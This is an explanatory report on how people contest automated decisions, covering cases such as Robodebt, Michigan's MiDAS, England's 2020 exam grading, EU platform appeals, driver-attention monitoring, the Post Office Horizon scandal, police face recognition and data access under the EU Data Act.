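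A test case that Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, ran for Deanna Amato finally ended the method. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. A group lawsuit then secured compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission explained how the scheme had lasted so long, and in 2025 the government agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation.

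In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS began accusing unemployed people of fraud in October 2013. It looked for mismatches between their statements and employers' records, and sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer used. People who didn't reply could automatically be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the disputed benefits. The state could then take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only then, long after the 30-day appeal period had ended. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites Rachael Kohl's research on the Michigan system as part of its evidence that benefits algorithms have done harm, such as ruining people's credit.

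Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, a few months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. The state then re-examined 22,427 of the findings and found that about 93% were wrong. This figure is a much better measure of error than a reversal rate because it covers people who never appealed. It also shows that the true error rate can be close to the upper limit. Compensation took far longer, with a separate group lawsuit settled for $20 million only in 2022.

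The pandemic prevented students in England from sitting their exams in 2020, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, set grades with a statistical model that drew on each school's past results. On 13 August, students learned that the model had lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades their teachers had proposed. They could not appeal simply because they disagreed with a grade. On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, but withdrew them that evening. After protests, heavy press coverage and threats of legal action, the government corrected the grades on 17 August by giving students the higher of their teachers' grade and the model's grade.

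| System | Start | What preceded the end of the method | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2016 | A test case in the Federal Court | Over three years |
| Michigan's fraud findings | October 2013 | A federal lawsuit | About two years |
| England's exam grades | 13 August 2020 | Protests, press coverage and legal threats | Four days |

The students had advantages that the welfare recipients lacked. They all received their results on the same morning, so the pattern was visible at once, and many learned what their teachers had proposed. University places were at stake within days. Robodebt letters, by contrast, reached households one at a time and suggested that the recipient had done something wrong, so people had little encouragement to compare their cases.

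The quick switch from the model's A-level grades to teachers' proposed grades raised the share at A or A* from about 28% to 38%, because teachers had proposed higher grades than students usually achieve. The switch removed unfair reductions, but it also gave some students better grades than they would probably have earned. Nobody checked which changes corrected unfair reductions, so not every changed grade should be counted as an error of the model.

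These cases became famous because ordinary correction failed, so they make individual appeals look weaker than they are. An agency that fixed a faulty rule after three complaints would not have faced a royal commission. Individual cases also gave the lawyers something to bring to court, but the appeals corrected the rule only when somebody connected them.

Audits often come late. In June 2026 Britain's National Audit Office reported on how the tax authority, HMRC, had cracked down on Child Benefit fraud. According to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), 23,000 families wrongly lost their benefit because data falsely indicated that they had emigrated. Staff had dropped a check against payroll records that could have shown a parent was still working in Britain. The auditors thought HMRC was right to look for innovative solutions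 but linked an error to staffing problems (Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026)). Their findings may prevent a repeat, but the families needed someone to check the payroll records before their payments stopped.

### What makes people appeal

People can't use a procedure they have never heard of. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about outside dispute bodies, but Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress on this. Users who find an appeal form may still struggle to make their case. The Commission provisionally found that Meta's appeals process made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed or to add evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied any breach but has committed to making its complaint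 system easily accessible (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

Organised help makes a difference to appeals. The three civil society organisations mentioned earlier accounted for over a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe decided after seeing the content, and 68% of their cases succeeded. They presumably chose strong cases, so the success rate doesn't show that their help improved anyone's chances. The organisations look for patterns in the decisions, such as hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters miss, which a single user could hardly do. Legal aid also mattered in Australia, because few people would pay a lawyer to contest a debt of a few thousand dollars.

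Another remedy is to make review automatic. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial of care on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. But the patient has to make the first appeal, and almost nine in ten denials are never appealed. Michigan's re-examination required nothing from the people affected.

AI can make appeals easier to write. American patients can use tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health to draft letters to their insurers. There is little public evidence on whether these letters succeed more often than letters similar patients write themselves. The tools could still increase the number of corrections considerably, because the high success rate of appeals in Medicare Advantage suggests that many patients would win if they appealed. They help less if the letter cites an invented medical study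 or if the patient never received a notice of the decision.

Price also matters, and making appeals easier could have a drawback. All eleven EU dispute bodies are free for users, while platforms pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this arrangement encourages quantity at the expense of quality. They describe a laboratory game by Fiala and Husovec in which access to an outside dispute process made a simulated platform's decisions more accurate. The outside decisions in that game were binding, and complainants paid a noticeable fee, which was refunded if they won.

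A refundable fee deters weak complaints more than strong ones. With a €10 fee, someone with a 60% chance of winning loses €4 on average, and someone with a 10% chance loses €9. But most people don't know their chances, and some can spare €10 more easily than others. The DSA allows a nominal fee, but competition between the bodies has pushed it to zero, and Hungary abolished the last remaining fee in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues coordinate or observe an industry working group of platforms, which would benefit from fewer disputes. Users won more than half of the cases the Centre could review, which doesn't suggest that free access has attracted mostly hopeless ones.

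### The load on reviewers

Ineligible complaints are a heavier burden. Nearly half of the disputes at both Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights fell outside the rules or lacked essential information, and someone had to screen them. The Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and took 65 days on average to decide. It says it has since more than doubled its team of reviewers and cut the average by two weeks. It could do this partly because platforms pay for each case. A public tribunal with a fixed budget would be more likely to develop a backlog. If it could decide 1,000 appeals a month but received 1,300, people who appealed after ten months would wait three months for a decision.

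Internal complaints are a much larger task. The DSA forbids platforms from deciding them solely by automated means, and a member of parliament questioned the enforcement of this rule in January (European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026)). Spending one minute on each of the 45.3 million complaints from the second half of 2025 would occupy more than 800 full-time employees for six months. That workload gives platforms good reason to let software decide and have someone click to confirm, as Cigna's doctors did when they rejected claims in batches, but the appeal would then have the same weakness as the original decision.

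Platforms can also shut out people who complain too often. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in that half-year, over 1.5 million of them at YouTube. This may be a sensible defence against spam, which AI tools make easy to produce. But the platform itself judges which complaints are unfounded, so it could also silence users who are often right.

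Letting the organisation reconsider before a dispute begins is a gentler way to save reviewers' time. Eder and colleagues report that platforms gave in at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, though the share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another.

Even with more appeals, the decisions nobody appeals would go unexamined. Reviewing a small random sample of them could show roughly how many were wrong, at little cost. Suppose independent reviewers checked 400 of the 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials that nobody appealed and found 30% of them wrong. Combined with the known reversals, this would put the share of all denials that were wrong at roughly 32% to 40%, instead of between 9% and 98%.

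## Connected devices and computer records

A welfare recipient who received a Robodebt letter could look for old payslips to disprove the debt, but someone in dispute with a device's owner often has no comparable evidence, because only the device recorded what happened and the owner holds the record. Cars, tills and police cameras also gain people's trust differently from chatbots, which answer when asked. A car can steer itself along a motorway for hours, and each uneventful minute makes the next seem less worth watching. Most devices give a single reading, with no caveat or alternative, and show almost nothing of how they produced it. The log they leave contains exact times and figures, so it looks objective even if a sensor was dirty or the software counted something twice.

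### How a car checks its driver's attention

Researchers have probably measured this kind of trust best in driver assistance. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane at a chosen speed but can't handle many common situations, so the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Partial automation safeguards* no evidence that these systems make driving safer and warns that they can let the driver's attention wander.

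Many cars monitor the driver's attention with a sensor that measures torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. If it detects none for a while, the car displays a reminder. The sensor doesn't detect where the driver is looking, it may miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and some owners have defeated it by hanging a weight on the wheel. Other cars have a camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. A camera can detect a driver reading messages with one hand on the wheel, but not one who stares at the road while thinking about something else.

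Warnings should escalate if the driver doesn't react. Under the standard in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a car should give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a message, within ten seconds. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or start to slow down. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car should slow further, contact the manufacturer's help service and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. At 110 km/h, even a car that meets this standard can travel about 300 metres unsupervised before the first alert.

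In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Ford's systems came close to meeting the monitoring requirements and reacted at once when testers covered the camera or the driver's face, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's system did not react to a covered camera, and Mercedes-Benz's had no such camera. The ratings cover only a car's safeguards and don't show that drivers of better-rated cars have fewer crashes.

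### What drivers learn from reminders

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* mentions two studies in which people did not always pay attention despite monitoring and reminders. In one, 14 people each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. In more than 12,000 miles with the system on, they received 3,858 reminders, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually ended a reminder within about three seconds by nudging the wheel.

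Reminders that escalated became almost two thirds less frequent between the first week and the last. Over the same period, drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of an alert. They also let go sooner after it stopped. They had learned that a nudge of the wheel was enough to satisfy the sensor. The number of completed responses is therefore a poor measure of attention, as it is when people click a compulsory button out of habit. However, the sample was only fourteen drivers, and a system that tracked their eyes would have been harder to satisfy.

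Changing how the steering assistance responds to drivers may keep them more involved than adding another alarm would. Some systems switch off or resist when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver steer a little without ending the assistance. IIHS found that drivers with the second kind of system were more inclined to take an active role. It sees this as a sign that small design differences can encourage safer habits, although another possible explanation is that people who like to steer choose such cars.

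Drivers may object less to such measures than users of a consumer app would. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* describes a survey in which respondents largely accepted several kinds of monitoring, and more preferred the hands-on versions of the features. They also overwhelmingly wanted to start lane changes themselves. But someone who approves of monitoring in a survey may still find it annoying on a long drive.

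### Autopilot and its name

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the main American vehicle safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. It identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead of it although an attentive driver would have had time to react. The agency concluded that Autopilot did too little to ensure drivers paid attention, given how freely it let them use it, and that drivers expected more of it than it could do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update with stronger alerts. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because drivers had to opt in to part of it and could easily undo that part.

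California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot". After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that the name followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The department accepted the findings in December but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name, according to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

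Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) quotes Tesla's reply that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". This is weak evidence that the name was harmless. A driver who overestimates a car and arrives safely has no reason to complain, just as a patient who doesn't know that a refusal was wrong has no reason to appeal. A survey published by the insurers' institute in 2019 provides better evidence. It gave about 2,000 drivers the names of five systems without saying who made them. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name.

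Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and so avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. A more accurate name should help new buyers most. It does less for an owner who trusts the car because they have driven it for three years without an accident.

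### The presumption that computers work

When a record from a device is used as evidence, courts in England and Wales presume that the computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and the presumption took its place, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

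A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove to the criminal standard that it worked. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* calls the defendant's threshold low in principle, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that in practice the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A defendant may have to raise a doubt about the software before receiving the error logs needed to do so.

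### How Horizon's figures became convictions

The Post Office required its branches to use an accounting system called Horizon, which added up each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash there should be. If the subpostmaster, who ran the branch, counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money. Suppose a customer deposited £2,000 and a fault recorded the deposit twice. Horizon's log would show two deposits at precise times, and it would calculate that the till should hold £4,000. The till would hold only £2,000, so the subpostmaster would appear to have lost or stolen the rest.

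More than 900 subpostmasters, over 50 a year, were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's records, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The preceding 11 years had 90 convictions, about eight a year, and most of those also came after Horizon's introduction. The increase could have come from a faulty system or from an accurate one that exposed dishonesty hidden by paper accounts. The convictions alone could not show which, but anyone who trusted Horizon could read the increase as proof of dishonesty.

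The presumption seems to have contributed indirectly, by leaving defendants to explain shortfalls that they couldn't investigate. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew about the faults. Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions, because a witness who knew a system could satisfy it by testifying that the system worked. An engineer from Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, gave evidence of that kind.

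A High Court judgment in December 2019 established that faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls. In May 2024 Parliament quashed convictions by statute because individual appeals were taking too long. Capture, software that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon, is still in dispute. In a Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*, a peer described how June Tooby, a postmistress who defended herself, told the judge why she thought Capture was wrong, and the judge dismissed her argument. According to Lord Beamish, the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal by March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

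### Where reform stands

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover records that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not material that a device captures, such as photographs and text messages. The two can be hard to separate. The ministry put breathalyser readouts in the second group, but a breathalyser calculates an alcohol concentration from a sensor's signal, and the calculation can be wrong.

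In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti and three other peers proposed bringing back section 69. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can create "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she feared that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, since prosecutors rely every day on text messages, medical records and printouts from the driver licensing agency. Baroness Kidron replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, there is all the more reason to test it.

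A narrower amendment followed in March. It would have let courts accept a record that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but otherwise required them to be satisfied that the record was reliable. This answers most of the minister's objection, because few defendants would dispute the time on a text message. In support, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister and said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests (Parallel Parliament). Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

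| Approach | Treatment of a computer record |
|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The party relying on it had to show that the computer worked |
| Present presumption | Courts assume that the computer worked unless there is evidence that it may not have |
| Amendment of March 2026, withdrawn | The court had to be satisfied of its reliability if someone could reasonably challenge it and did |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | The judge screens machine-generated output before trial much like expert testimony |

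The Victims and Courts Act 2026 left in place the common-law presumption that a computer was working properly. At the start of May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft on computer evidence for ministers to discuss with peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The draft covered records that mix hearsay with direct evidence. In Horizon's case, an entry that a clerk typed would be hearsay, while the balance that the software calculated would be the machine's own output. Separating the two would help a court see what it was relying on, but procedure rules can't abolish a common-law presumption. The amending rules that the committee made in June left the part on hearsay unchanged (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules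 2026* (2026)).

American rule-makers are considering a different approach. Under proposed Rule 707, courts would treat machine-generated output before trial "in essentially the same way as expert testimony" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Report to the Standing Committee*, 2025). A judge would consider whether the method is reliable and suits the case, as well as whether the computer was working at the time.

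PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of researchers on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated. A system that estimates probabilities can work as its developers intended and still identify the wrong person.

### Face recognition and corroboration

Police face recognition software can flag innocent people even when it is working as designed. Suppose officers compare a picture from a shop camera with a million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 100,000. It will list about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database, the list contains about 11 people, and without other evidence each has roughly a one in 11 chance of being the culprit. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent.

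Many police departments therefore treat a match only as a lead and require officers to find other evidence before an arrest. The Florence policy in Osorio's case requires this, and whether the detective broke it is still in dispute. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on 23 American departments with detailed records of their use of the technology. Fifteen had arrested people on the basis of a match, without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own guidelines. This doesn't show how often officers break the rules, because most departments keep no such records or don't release them.

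Even officers who look for evidence to corroborate a face match may not find anything independent. If they show a witness a line-up that includes the matched person, the witness is likely to pick that person, because the software chose them for their resemblance to the culprit. The match and the identification then look like two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the same resemblance. Phone location data or a bank record could contradict the match because neither depends on the person's appearance.

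Detroit changed its rules in June 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. Officers now need other reliable evidence before they can arrest someone identified by a match, even if a line-up directly followed it. The settlement also provides for training and an audit of earlier cases. Without an audit, a department learns of a violation mainly when an innocent person can afford to sue.

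Private users often have no comparable rule. In the February debate, a peer described cases in which shop staff accused shoppers of theft after a watchlist match, then later found they had the wrong person. The peer said the shops' reaction was that the system was infallible. This evidence is anecdotal, but staff have little chance to corroborate a match because the shopper is already at the door.

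### Access to the data

Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a record without proper access to the system that produced it. Access mattered in a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Florida, where a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla told her family's lawyers that it could not find key data from the crash, so they hired a specialist who recovered it from the car's computer. Few people in a dispute over a device could pay for such a search. In August 2025 a jury held Tesla partly responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla blamed the driver and said that it had not withheld the data deliberately.

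Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let people who own, rent or lease a connected product demand the data it generates from whoever holds them, usually the manufacturer. The holder must supply readily available data free of charge, along with the information needed to interpret them, and must pass them to a third party if the user asks. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give users direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

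Suppose a manufacturer says that a driver ignored three warnings before a crash. The driver could request the torque readings and alert times, and have an independent engineer check whether the sensor had missed a hand on the wheel. Without the readings, the driver could only deny the manufacturer's account. The same right would let the owner of a fitness watch examine the measurements behind a claim about their location or activity.

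The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not conclusions that a company derives from them with its own complex algorithms. The driver could obtain the torque readings, but perhaps not the score used to class them as inattentive. A company can also refuse in exceptional cases if disclosing trade secrets would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Only the user has this right, so a pedestrian whom the car hit has no claim to its data under the Act, and neither does a suspect whom police identified with their own software. Both have to rely on privacy law or on a court ordering disclosure.
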